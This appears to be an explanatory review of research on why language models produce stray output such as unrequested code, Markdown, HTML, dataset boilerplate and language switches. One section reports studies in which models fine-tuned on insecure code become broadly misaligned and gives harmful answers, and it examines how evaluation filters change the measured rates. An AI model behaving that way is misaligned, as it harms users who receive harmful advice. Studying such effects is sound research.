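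Programming and mathematics made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output, compared with 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Qwen's exam questions formed a distinct cluster. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. GPT-OSS-120B was labelling some of its own output, so Kwon and Zou had Claude and Gemini models relabel about 33,000 texts. All three labellers agreed on the exact category only 63% of the time, but the broad differences between model families remained.

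Some outputs got stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou call a passage degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurs five or more times in a row and the repetition takes up at least 5% of the output. This happened in 6.8% of all samples, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. What the models repeated also differed:

| Model family | Average length of repeated phrase | Degenerate samples with polite chat phrases | With exam-style answer phrases | With Chinese text |
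|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 42 characters | 26.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.9% |
| DeepSeek | 143 characters | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama | 218 characters | 14.6% | 4.5% | under 0.9% |
| Qwen | 250 characters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 9.0% |

The polite phrases include "feel free to" and "let me know", and the answer phrases include "correct answer is". GPT-OSS's phrases are short because many consist only of formatting. Empty code blocks account for 34.0% of them. One DeepSeek sample repeated a data record in the format of ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The record contained a mathematics question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt". Kwon and Zou point out that DeepSeek may have memorised the record or made it up. Even if DeepSeek invented the content, it had very probably seen the format in training.

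GPT-OSS may have seen a great deal of code in training and Qwen a great many exams, but neither can be checked because the training mixtures are secret. Kwon and Zou offer the explanation for Qwen only as a hypothesis, and their summary for Together AI, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), calls the mechanism behind such outputs unclear. All 16 models had also been trained further after pretraining, and RL on mathematics problems could make mathematical text more likely without adding any to the data. Expository openings produced more medicine and biology, while conversational ones produced more mathematics and programming, so different openings would give different percentages.

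### Dataset fingerprints in model output

A stronger test of the link to training data requires models whose data is public. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studied seven large pretraining datasets, all filtered from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It uses "fingerprint" for the features that reveal which dataset a text came from. A small language model trained as a classifier distinguished texts from two of these datasets, C4 and FineWeb, with 88% accuracy. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task, where guessing would give 50%.

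Formatting helps classifiers identify which dataset a text came from. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features from C4 and FineWeb, a newly trained classifier's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63.5%, so vocabulary also helps. In DCLM-Baseline, another of the datasets, the text-extraction software often inserted line breaks between sentences, so a model's training text contains many line breaks that the pages' writers didn't put there.

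Mansour and Heckel then took three base models, each pretrained on a different one of these datasets, and had each generate 8,192 texts from a single opening token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the right source for 89.15% of the generated texts, compared with 89.76% of real ones, so the output kept nearly all the patterns that the classifier used to tell the datasets apart.

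Mansour and Heckel also tested whether a model's output reflects the proportions of its training mixture. They generated 2,048 texts from each of two small models pretrained on known shares of sources such as books, Wikipedia, web pages and program code, then sorted the texts with a classifier trained on the original sources. The resulting shares were close to the true ones for most sources, although the classifier confused C4 with other Common Crawl text. One of the models had seen no scientific papers or Stack Exchange posts, and almost none of its texts received those labels.

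At least for small base models, this supports the idea behind Kwon and Zou's inference, which is that a model given almost no prompt writes different kinds of text in roughly the proportions it was trained on. It doesn't show that the same is true of GPT-OSS or Qwen, which have had much more training after the base-model stage. The classifier also needs a list of candidate sources in advance, because it assigns every text to one of them, even if the text came from somewhere else.

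Supervised fine-tuning weakens these fingerprints but doesn't erase them. When choosing between two of the datasets, the classifier was right for 99.0% of original texts, 97.4% of texts from base models and 89.1% of texts from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning data can also leave detectable traces in a model's output. Mansour and Heckel gave several commercial-scale models prompts from OpenHermes, a public fine-tuning dataset. A small classifier could tell most pairs of models apart by their answers, but it did no better than guessing on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. A much larger classifier still got 30% of that pair's answers wrong. The two models were easier to tell apart on prompts from other datasets, so Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such training could have this effect,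 they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The larger classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. Training on another model's answers can therefore make the two models harder to tell apart, but confirming that this happened with DeepSeek-V3 would require DeepSeek's records.

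## Why does a model answer an ordinary request with code?

A model can answer an ordinary request with code because the request's wording resembles the prompts in a coding dataset. Tülu 3 tends to write code when a request is in elaborate English, even if the task has nothing to do with programming. In one example from Murray and colleagues, it used code to solve a problem about language.

### Formal English as a cue

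The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset, Evol CodeAlpaca. That dataset has 107,276 prompts, so at most about 1.6% of them contain the word. A word this rare is unlikely to cause the habit of answering with code on its own. Murray and colleagues used their tracing tool to identify a broader cue, "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", of which "elucidate" is an easily counted example.

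A user who writes formally usually uses several such words in one request. Each one strengthens the cue to write code, though the second adds less than the first because formal words tend to occur together. Only about 300 uses of "elucidate" appear outside the coding dataset, so the training data contains little evidence that people also use such words when they want prose.

This explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. Murray and colleagues retrained models to test other habits, such as the phrase "I hope it is correct", but not this one. One could test it directly by rewording the coding prompts in plain English and training a second model on them. If the vocabulary is the cue, the second model should write less code for formal requests but still write programs when asked.

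### Unrequested code in commercial models

Murray and colleagues also used SURF, their automated search tool, to look for unnecessary code in responses from six commercial models. The table shows the share of each model's 75 final search outputs that broke the rubric. These figures don't measure how often users would see the problem.

| Model | Final outputs with unnecessary code |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 47% |
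| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% |

Tülu 3 may have come first partly because SURF's starting pool came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, and so probably favoured cues that model responds to.

GPT-5.1 scored 0 but wrote unneeded code in at least one case. The prompt described a plan to take a walk if it was sunny, read a book indoors if it was raining, visit a museum if it was cloudy and drink hot chocolate if it was snowing. GPT-5.1 replied with a Python program that checks a variable called "weather" and calls functions with names such as "go_for_a_walk". Murray and colleagues suspect that the repeated "if" was the cue. Python also uses "if" to express alternatives, so a series of English conditions looks a little like a program. The score may still be 0 because the example came from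 a different search, or because the judge scored it below the threshold for a violation.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered one simple query with code that would send the user's request back to Anthropic's API. Outsiders can't trace such answers to a dataset because the companies keep their training data secret. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also readily turn to programming when given no topic, but they are different models from GPT-5.1.

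Newer models have since replaced most of the commercial models in the table, and the scores above can't be carried over to them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, but for self-contradiction rather than unrequested code.

### LaTeX and invented calculations

Tülu 3 can also write unhelpful code because of how a mathematics problem is typeset. LaTeX is a notation for typesetting formulas that uses, for example, a dollar sign on each side of mathematical text. NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, makes up 6.8% of the SFT mixture. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% of the prompts in the other mathematics datasets. Even if NuminaMath supplied only a tenth of all the mathematics prompts, about 97% of those with LaTeX would come from it.

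In NuminaMath, 65% of responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra and other symbolic mathematics. This approach works well for a model connected to a Python interpreter, which runs the model's code and returns the result. Tülu 3 has no interpreter, so when it imitates these solutions, it may write the code and then make up the result, predicting the digits as it would any other text.

Murray and colleagues tested the cue by adding LaTeX to problems from another collection, MetaMathQA, without changing their meaning. For example, in a question about a sequence that starts 1,000,000; 500,000; 250,000, they put dollar signs around the numbers and a LaTeX command at the start. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong. The behavior persisted even after Tülu 3's reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct answers.

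The rise in sympy use is good evidence that LaTeX acts as a cue. But sympy may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, since unnecessary markup might make a problem harder for any model. Testing a model trained on other data would help to settle this, and Murray and colleagues made such a comparison in a related experiment. They rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction prompts, which have labels such as "Context:" and usually call for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B's responses and accuracy hardly changed. Although the cue was different, the result shows that a harmless change of format can make one model less accurate because of its training and hardly affect another.

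### Models fine-tuned on insecure code

Unrequested code also turns up in research on "emergent misalignment", the finding that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 after fine-tuning models on code with undisclosed security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or when the prompts said the insecure code was for teaching.

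The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or which historical figures to invite to dinner. None of them calls for a program, but the models sometimes write one. Dubiński and colleagues reprint the instructions for the language model that judges the answers. It must return the label CODE for "python code unrelated to the question", and the instructions include the sentence "Our models sometimes do this." Dubiński and colleagues used these instructions for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, among others. It is hard to estimate how often the models answer with code, because researchers remove those answers before they calculate the misalignment rate.

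A model trained on the insecure-code dataset can answer with code without a cue like the one Tülu 3 learned. Every response in the dataset is code, so the training never shows the model when to write prose. Only its earlier training favours prose, but that is evidently enough most of the time. The data can also affect the content of prose answers. When Graham and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code how it differed from a standard assistant, many of its replies had "a coding flavor".

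In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes, some of them poisonous, and then asked them general questions and variants of those questions about fishing or the sea. They used a second judge to remove any answer that gave a recipe or focused on preparing food when the question hadn't directly asked for that. The need for this filter suggests that these models also carried the form of their training data into unrelated answers.

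It would help to know how often models trained on secure code also answer ordinary requests with code. If they do so just as often, the cause is the form of the training responses. A lower rate would mean that the security flaws must play some part, perhaps by damaging the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant more than secure code does.

The amount of misalignment also varies between models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) leaves the insecure-code dataset out of its experiments and cites earlier work in which, among Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 4.0% for an insecure-code run on the general-purpose Llama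 3.1 8B, below the paper's 6% threshold for calling a model dangerous.

### How code answers distort misalignment rates

Researchers have to decide what to do with a Python program that answers a question about dinner guests. Dubiński and colleagues usually filter the answers in this order:

1. They remove answers that a separate judge labels as substantial code.
2. They remove answers with a coherence score of 50 or less out of 100.
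3. They remove answers for which the alignment judge gave a label, such as CODE or REFUSAL, instead of a number.
4. They count the remaining answers with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned.

The misalignment rate is the share of the *remaining* answers that are misaligned. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are code, 12 are harmful prose and 48 are harmless prose. The rate then depends heavily on how the researchers treat the code:

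| Treatment of the 40 code answers | Calculation | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 12 / 60 | 20% |
| Count them as harmless | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Count half as harmful because the code is insecure | 32 / 100 | 32% |

Removing the code answers makes sense for measuring how often the model's conversational answers are harmful. The 12% rate, which counts all answers, is the one to use for measuring how often a user would receive harmful prose. Removing the code can also make a model appear to get worse only because it writes more code. If code answers rose from 40 to 60, replacing only harmless prose, the rate would rise from 20% to 30% with no increase in harmful answers.

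Figures in *Position* (2026) show the size of this effect in practice, although its filter is for coherence rather than code. Its experiments used models trained on unusual preferences, with 1,200 answers per model. A model trained on aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 (5.88%) were misaligned. One trained on scatological preferences gave 1,039 coherent answers, of which 47 (4.52%) were misaligned. As shares of all 1,200 answers, the rates would be 4.5% and 3.9%, so more than half of the gap between the two models comes from the filter.

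Studies also filter answers differently. Nghiem and colleagues remove answers labelled as code, refusals or incoherent. The judge in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) can return only a number, so a code answer is removed only if its coherence score is low. But the judge's instructions list "irrelevant" as a reason for a low score, which should catch much of the unrelated code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, remove answers with a coherence score below 30 and count alignment scores below 50 as misaligned. An answer with an alignment score of 40 would count as misaligned in their study but not in that of Dubiński and colleagues.

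Even the score calculation can let code through. Tan and colleagues average the judge's possible numbers, weighted by probability, and discard an answer only if the numbers' total probability is below 25%. If the judge assigned a probability of 70% to the label CODE and 30% to numbers, the answer would stay in the results with a score based on that 30%.

Dubiński and colleagues put some questions inside a template for Flask, a Python tool for building websites. In one set of these tests they removed only incoherent answers, presumably because code is a natural response to the template, and they raised the coherence threshold for Flask prompts from 50 to 99. A comparison between plain and Flask prompts therefore reflects both a change in the model's behaviour and a change in which answers were counted.

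These problems are too small to explain why GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose from below 0.4% to 22.3% when the prompt asked for a Python string. Even if the filters had removed nine out of ten answers to prompts with that instruction and none of the others, misaligned answers would still have made up 2.2% of all answers to those prompts, more than five times the rate without the instruction.

Graham and colleagues raise the broader concern that a misalignment rate doesn't show whether a model has stable bad aims or switches between incompatible personas. Their insecure-code version of GPT-4.1 solved 78% of the problems in a test of school mathematics, compared with 94% for the original model. Its answers also contradicted each other. Across 175 questions, each asked 20 times, they were as varied as if the model held about 2.4 incompatible positions per question, compared with an average of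 1.06 for the commercial models. Stray code may be another sign that the training has damaged the model. When Graham and colleagues added reasoning to the training responses, the mathematics score recovered to 93%, but the model still contradicted itself far more than the commercial ones.

### When is code a reasonable answer?

Code can be helpful even if nobody asked for it. One of GPT-5.1's excessive answers suggested ways to find the current time. A model without a clock can't give the time itself, but a programmer might be glad of a line of Python that does. Murray and colleagues accept that such answers are "not necessarily bad solutions" but object that they go beyond what a simple query calls for. That is a judgement about what the user probably wanted, and a judge with a more tolerant rubric would probably have given most models in their table lower scores.

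Readers can't easily check how Murray and colleagues decided which code was unnecessary, because they print their rubric for wrongly contradicting the user, with levels of severity and examples, but not the one for unnecessary code. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to apply the printed rubric. If it also judged the code answers, it didn't obviously favour itself, since it has the highest score for unnecessary code of any commercial model.

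The definition of a code answer is equally unsettled in the misalignment studies. Dubiński and colleagues' alignment judge uses the label CODE only for Python unrelated to the question, while their separate code judge uses it for any substantial Python. If the question is which historical figures to invite to dinner, a short program that prints a guest list answers it, so the alignment judge should give it a numerical score, but the code judge would remove it.

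Some responses with code are wrong regardless of taste. Murray and colleagues describe a request to explain mergesort, a method of sorting a list, in ten words or less and without code. The response was long and full of code. Tülu 3's invented sympy results are also errors, because they lead to wrong answers.

When people disagree about whether code was a suitable answer, researchers could still test whether the wording of the request made code more likely. They could write the same request in plain and in formal English, sample many answers to each, and count the code blocks. If the formal version produced more code, that would show that wording affects the form of the answer, whether or not a particular user would have welcomed the code.

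## Why do HTML, Markdown and dataset boilerplate appear in ordinary prose?

Developers strip most of the HTML from web pages before pretraining, but markup and boilerplate still reach the training data. Extraction software turns headings and lists into Markdown, conversations copied from chat websites include pieces of the website, and some fine-tuning examples answer a plain question with the wrong kind of text. There is fairly good evidence that these sources cause Tülu 3's unwanted short stories, but very little that they cause raw HTML tags in output.

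### From web page to training text

Very little of a web page's code is text that anyone reads. *HTLM* (2021) describes a model deliberately trained on simplified HTML. The simplification removed 94% of a page's characters on average but kept the general markup.

Most pipelines go further and remove the tags too. *AICC* (2025), which presents a 7.3-trillion-token dataset, gives the example of a page with the heading "Hello world!" and an advertisement. The parser keeps the main content, drops the advertisement and converts the heading to Markdown as "# Hello world!". The training text therefore contains a hash sign that the page's writer never typed and its readers never saw.

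Page furniture, such as navigation links and cookie notices, is harder to remove because it consists of ordinary words. *UltraX* (2026) uses a language model to clean text from a web crawl. Its instructions are to delete such items, along with "Subscribe" prompts, "Add to cart" buttons, "You may also like" sections and HTML entities, which are codes such as "&amp;gt;" for the greater-than sign. The instructions also treat deleting too much as worse than deleting too little, so the model should keep text when in doubt, and some page furniture will survive.

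The choice of extraction software also determines how much Markdown a dataset contains. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg traced these choices for several well-known datasets. C4's developers kept only lines that ended in punctuation such as a full stop, which removed most headings. FineWeb's extractor writes list markers by default but omits the hash signs of headings. Books3, a book collection that makes up 12% of the 2020 dataset The Pile, went through a converter that produces Markdown by default. Meta's developers deliberately removed Markdown from Llama 3's training data after finding that it harmed a model trained mainly on web data.

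Freeburg's counts show the results. Structural markup here includes headings and lists but not bold text or code.

| Dataset | Documents with any structural markup | Documents with Markdown headings |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4.0% | 0.02% |
| The Pile | 15.1% | 3.97% |
| FineWeb | 21.5% | 0.12% |
| DCLM | 27.2% | 0.98% |
| FinePDFs | 56.5% | 7.63% |
| Dolma 3, PDF text | 74.0% | 33.3% |

The last two datasets consist of text from PDF files. Software for converting PDFs often writes Markdown, and the Dolma 3 text came from a model that reads images of the pages. The exact figures are uncertain because there is no record of how Freeburg sampled most of the datasets. A repeat count of the Dolma 3 text found headings in about 21% of documents, compared with 33.3% in the original count, though 69.3% still had some markup.

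Most of the Markdown that PDF converters add to prose probably stands where the original had a real heading or list. Freeburg tested nine converter set-ups on 50 documents with known structure. They marked slightly too little structure, contrary to Freeburg's prediction that they would invent headings in continuous prose. However, two of three tools marked much more on real technical PDFs than on ones Freeburg had typeset, and the test included no image-reading model of the kind used to produce the Dolma 3 text.

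### Does selection for quality favour Markdown?

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg argues that developers who select training data for quality also select for Markdown, because much of the best-organised text online comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where users write in Markdown. This is plausible, but Freeburg doesn't measure the effect, and C4's punctuation rule, which was also a quality filter, had the opposite effect.

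There is better evidence that developers favour Markdown when they choose an extractor. Freeburg notes that training on text from AICC's parser, which preserves a page's structure, gave average scores on thirteen benchmarks 1.08 percentage points higher than training on text from FineWeb's extractor. A developer who picks the highest-scoring extractor may end up with more Markdown without intending to.

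*The Last Fingerprint* also describes training corpora as "dominated by markdown-formatted text". Freeburg's later counts don't support this for web text, where between 4% and 27% of documents in the table have any structural markup. Markdown may still be very common in the documentation and forum posts that most resemble a chatbot's answers, but neither paper measures that.

### Where Markdown habits start

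*The Last Fingerprint* measures model output. In Freeburg's essay experiment, ten of the twelve models used some Markdown when the request didn't mention format, and only Claude Haiku 3.5 did when the request ruled it out. Most models wrote on ten everyday topics, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on only three. So Markdown is a default that most models can drop when asked.

Freeburg compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the Markdown habit predates fine-tuning. The base model produced 28 Markdown features in 8,186 words, or 3.4 per thousand, and the instruction-tuned version produced 5 in 9,241 words, or 0.5 per thousand. Freeburg takes this as a sign that pretraining on Markdown creates a tendency that later training can strengthen or weaken. But Llama 3's developers had removed Markdown from its web data, so the base model must have learned these features elsewhere, perhaps from code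 repositories. The counts are also noisy, since the same instruction-tuned model had a rate of 1.9 per thousand in the main experiment.

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* suggests that the habit comes from later training, because its base models added no clear excess of Markdown to plain prose. Freeburg had four of them continue passages of about 7,900 tokens from published books. However, the result does not rule out a rate of up to 11 markup tokens per thousand, so the base models could still have a habit about as strong as GPT-4.1's. At low temperature, nearly all the continuations also collapsed into repetition, and only 77 of 1,328 passed Freeburg's check for it.

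Freeburg got a clearer result by removing chapter headings from the books and checking whether the models would write new ones where the next chapter began. Under normal sampling, without the repetition problem, one model added a heading in 0 of 31 continuations and another in 1 of 31. Even 0 of 31 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the test rules out these two models adding headings often, but not occasionally.

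The two papers' base-model results can both be right, because the prompts were different. After several thousand tokens of a novel, the likely continuation is more novel-like prose, whereas a one-line request for an essay leaves the format open. In an exploratory analysis, Freeburg found that two small base models gave more probability to markup when the preceding text contained Markdown headings than when it had none. A chat that already has headings and bullets may therefore encourage more of them.

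Freeburg also cites an experiment in which a classifier used only a text's Markdown features to identify which of four model families had written it. It was right 77.7% of the time for instruction-tuned models and 38.5% for base models, compared with 25% for guessing. With the full text, it identified base models 87.3% of the time. Most of the differences in Markdown style between families therefore seem to arise after pretraining. The experiment doesn't show which post-training stage is responsible, and *The Last Fingerprint* uses "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as shorthand for all of them. The paper's suggestion that technically minded raters prefer structured answers is a conjecture.

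Removing Markdown symbols from training text may not remove the style. In a separate test, Freeburg measured how well five base models predicted the prose after a heading in 21 books. Replacing a Markdown heading with the same words on a plain line made no measurable difference to how the models used the earlier text, but deleting the line made the prose harder to predict. If chat models treat headings the same way, a model trained on text without hash signs could still divide its answers into short titled parts.

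### Are em dashes a remnant of Markdown?

The main claim of *The Last Fingerprint* is that Markdown also explains why some models use so many em dashes. Dashes often mark boundaries in Markdown files, as list markers and horizontal rules. Freeburg proposes that models learn this use, and that the em dash survives an instruction to avoid Markdown because it is also normal punctuation. Four models wrote essays under three sets of instructions, with these numbers of em dashes per thousand words:

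| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. The counts show that GPT-4.1 persistently uses em dashes, even when told not to, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause. The em dash has no function in Markdown, so there is no reason to expect a model to drop it when obeying a ban that mentions only headings and bullets.

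If both habits came from Markdown, models that use more Markdown should also use more em dashes. Across the twelve models in the main experiment, the two rates correlate at about 0.57, which gives the idea some support. But Claude Opus 4.6 used few Markdown features and many em dashes, and models from the same company are hardly independent cases. The dashes could also come from 19th-century books in the training data, or from raters who think dashes sound educated. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test, because high rates can be explained as fine-tuning amplifying the habit and low rates as fine-tuning suppressing it.

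### Remnants of chat websites

Developers fine-tuned some early open chat models on conversations from chat websites. For example, the research group LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama 2 on conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT, according to its *Vicuna Model Card*. Such conversations can arrive as HTML, with the text of buttons and error messages mixed into the answers.

FastChat's *clean_sharegpt*, a script from LMSYS's software, shows what this data looked like. It does the following:

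1. It converts the HTML to Markdown, so headings and lists in ChatGPT's answers become Markdown headings and lists.
2. It deletes "Copy code", the label of a button on each block of code.
3. It deletes counters such as "2 / 3" at the start of a message, which apparently showed which version of a regenerated answer the user was viewing.
4. It deletes character and word counts that follow the word "Copy".
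5. It discards conversations with a reply that begins "Too many requests in 1 hour. Try again later."
6. It discards conversations that contain "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT".

The first step keeps ChatGPT's formatting on purpose, so a model trained on the result would learn to answer in Markdown. The other steps would miss a counter in the middle of a message, or a sentence that begins "As an AI language model" and names no company.

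Similar remnants turn up in output. In *Mostly unusable output, lots of rejections, disclaimers*, a complaint about a model on the hosting site Hugging Face, hoper2 reports that the model sometimes called itself "a language model developed by OpenAI" when asked about code. FastChat's sixth step would remove a conversation containing that phrase. The model may have learned it from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, or from pretraining, since people have posted many such answers on the web.

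*What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) describes an older case with a clearer source. It examined GPT-2 after fine-tuning on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that marks headings with equals signs. Some outputs began with text that probably came from GPT-2's original training data, then switched to WikiText's style, usually at an equals sign, which no ordinary web page would have done. This shows that a dataset's notation can spread to other text. Because the fine-tuning used only one dataset, it doesn't show what makes a model imitate one dataset in a mixture rather than another.

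### Unwanted stories and textbook passages

A model can also pick up the conventions of a genre. Tülu 3 sometimes answers simple questions with a titled short story. Murray and colleagues found many such examples in the model's SFT data. In one, the user asks how to encourage a child's passion for reading, and the response begins "Title: Alex's Literary Adventure: A Tale of Curiosity and Courage".

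The story examples are bad data. Murray and colleagues see no useful lesson in them, whereas the formal wording that makes Tülu 3 write code came from prompts that did call for code. The model seems to have learned to associate short, simple questions with fiction. At the roughly 8% rate Murray and colleagues measured, a user asking ten such questions would have a 57% chance of getting at least one story.

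Murray and colleagues did not retrain Tülu 3 without the story examples, so the evidence is less direct than for "I hope it is correct". It is still strong, because the same unusual pairing of a practical question with a titled story appears in both the data and the output. Pretraining text contains many stories, but seldom as answers to questions about parenting.

In the model card for *Phi-2*, a small model released in 2023, Microsoft warns that the model often adds irrelevant text after its first answer. Microsoft attributes this to a training dataset that was "primarily textbooks", which leads to "textbook-like responses". The data included synthetic text from GPT-3.5 and filtered web pages, and the company said it focused on "textbook-quality" data.

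In the same warning, Microsoft also notes that Phi-2 is a base model. It had no instruction tuning, so little in its training taught it to stop after one answer. That explains why it produces extra text, and the textbook data could explain why this text resembles a textbook. Microsoft reports no experiment that separates the two effects, such as training a similar base model on other data.

### Habits, missing stop signals and display faults

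A user who sees stray markup or extra text usually can't tell whether the model learned it, the software failed to end the answer, or the website displayed it incorrectly. A few checks help to separate these causes:

| Check | Learned habit | Missing stop signal or wrong chat template | Display fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the raw output | Stray form is there | Stray form is there, often after a complete answer | Output is normal |
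| Use the correct template and stop signal | Stray form remains | Stray form disappears | No change |
| Open the output in another viewer | Stray form remains | Stray form remains | Stray form disappears |

In *Locale detector return value issues*, posted on the support forum for the forum software Discourse, a user explains that Discourse had asked a language model for only the language code of each post. The model sometimes put "en" inside a code fence, which Discourse didn't recognise, so it started translating posts into the language they were already in. A log of the raw output shows that the backticks came from the model, which makes a learned habit likely. At other times the model put quotation marks around the language code, but it may have just copied those from the example in the prompt.

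In other reports, the website seems to be the cause. In *Code snippets being interpreted in HTML format in HuggingChat*, a user saw an HTML entity wherever a program needed a greater-than sign. In *Errors in printing the chat*, users of the same service had broken code blocks with several models, until a member of staff wrote "Should be fixed!" A fault that affects several models and ends with a repair to the website is unlikely to come from training data. *Chat is showing HTML tags in quotes* describes an answer in a writing app that looked normal as it arrived but showed HTML once it was complete. The most likely cause is the app's final processing step.

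Missing stop signals are harder to distinguish from learned habits because the extra text often follows a format the model learned in training. In *Finetuned a model, but it replies like insane*, a developer's fine-tuned model kept writing both sides of a conversation, labelled "User:" and "Sophia:". It had evidently learned the labels from the fine-tuning data, but it kept going because nothing ended its turn. Another forum member suggested stopping the output at the next "User:", which would cut off the extra text without changing what the model had learned.

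Sometimes the available details aren't enough to identify the cause of stray text. In *Dataset used for fine-tuning banghua/Qwen3-0.6B-SFT*, a student's fine-tuned Qwen model repeated its answers and displayed the markers that normally enclose its reasoning, while the teacher's version did neither. The student didn't know which data and settings the teacher had used, and a difference in either could be the cause.

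### What about raw HTML?

There appears to be no controlled study of raw HTML tags leaking into a model's prose. The evidence consists of reports such as *Fine-tuned model output crazy*, where a developer describes a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered a question with "div" tags, which mark out sections of a web page, until it reached the length limit. The tags may have been in the fine-tuning data, and FastChat's script has a pattern for deleting them from ShareGPT conversations. The model could also have produced one tag by chance and then fallen into a loop, as GPT-OSS does with empty code blocks. The post doesn't include the training data, so either explanation is possible.

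Pretraining data probably contains few raw tags outside code and pages about web development, but a few extraction failures would add many. If simplifying a page removes 94% of its characters, the raw version is about 17 times as long as the simplified one. If one page in a hundred were left raw, those pages would supply about 15% of all characters, although later filters would presumably remove many such pages.

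Uncleaned fine-tuning data seems a more likely source of stray tags in chat answers than code repositories. HTML in a repository appears among other code, so a model can learn to keep it there. In an uncleaned chat log, the tags are inside answers to ordinary questions, so training on it would teach the model to put them there. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on ShareGPT conversations with the HTML intact and another on the same conversations after cleaning, then counting the tags in each copy's answers.

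## Why does a model change language when nobody asked it to?

A model that writes its whole answer in the wrong language has usually had too little fine-tuning on answers in the user's language. Single stray words are harder to explain. They tend to appear where no next token is much more likely than the others, and in some models, tokens from languages that are common in the training data also have a numerical advantage.

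### How common is it?

The 2024 results of the Language Confusion Benchmark cover models that are now old, but they compare models with very different training on the same prompts. Marchisio and colleagues tested 12 models in 15 languages. The table gives line-level pass rates, the percentage of responses with every line in the right language, for prompts that should be answered in the language they are written in.

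| Model | Average | German | Spanish | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 59.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 31.0 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

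Llama 3 did not answer a single Korean prompt entirely in Korean, and it did worse in German than Llama 2. Llama 3.1, the next release, has the same number of parameters but almost never failed this test, so the earlier failures can't have been a limit of models that size.

Models failed more often when explicitly asked for another language. When an English prompt asked for an answer in one of the other 14 languages, Llama 3 complied fully 30.3% of the time, Llama 3.1 81.4% and GPT-4o 92.4%. GPT-4o's rate was 97.4% on short synthetic prompts but 82.1% on complex ones written by people. Marchisio and colleagues found no clear effect of prompt length itself, but the position of the request mattered. Command R complied about 85% of the time when the request stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, but only 69% when it was part of a sentence, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

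In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team published rates for more recent models. These rates come from the team's translation test, in which any Latin letter counts as an error. The table shows the percentage of translations with at least one stray character.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
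| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 2.27 | 5.07 |

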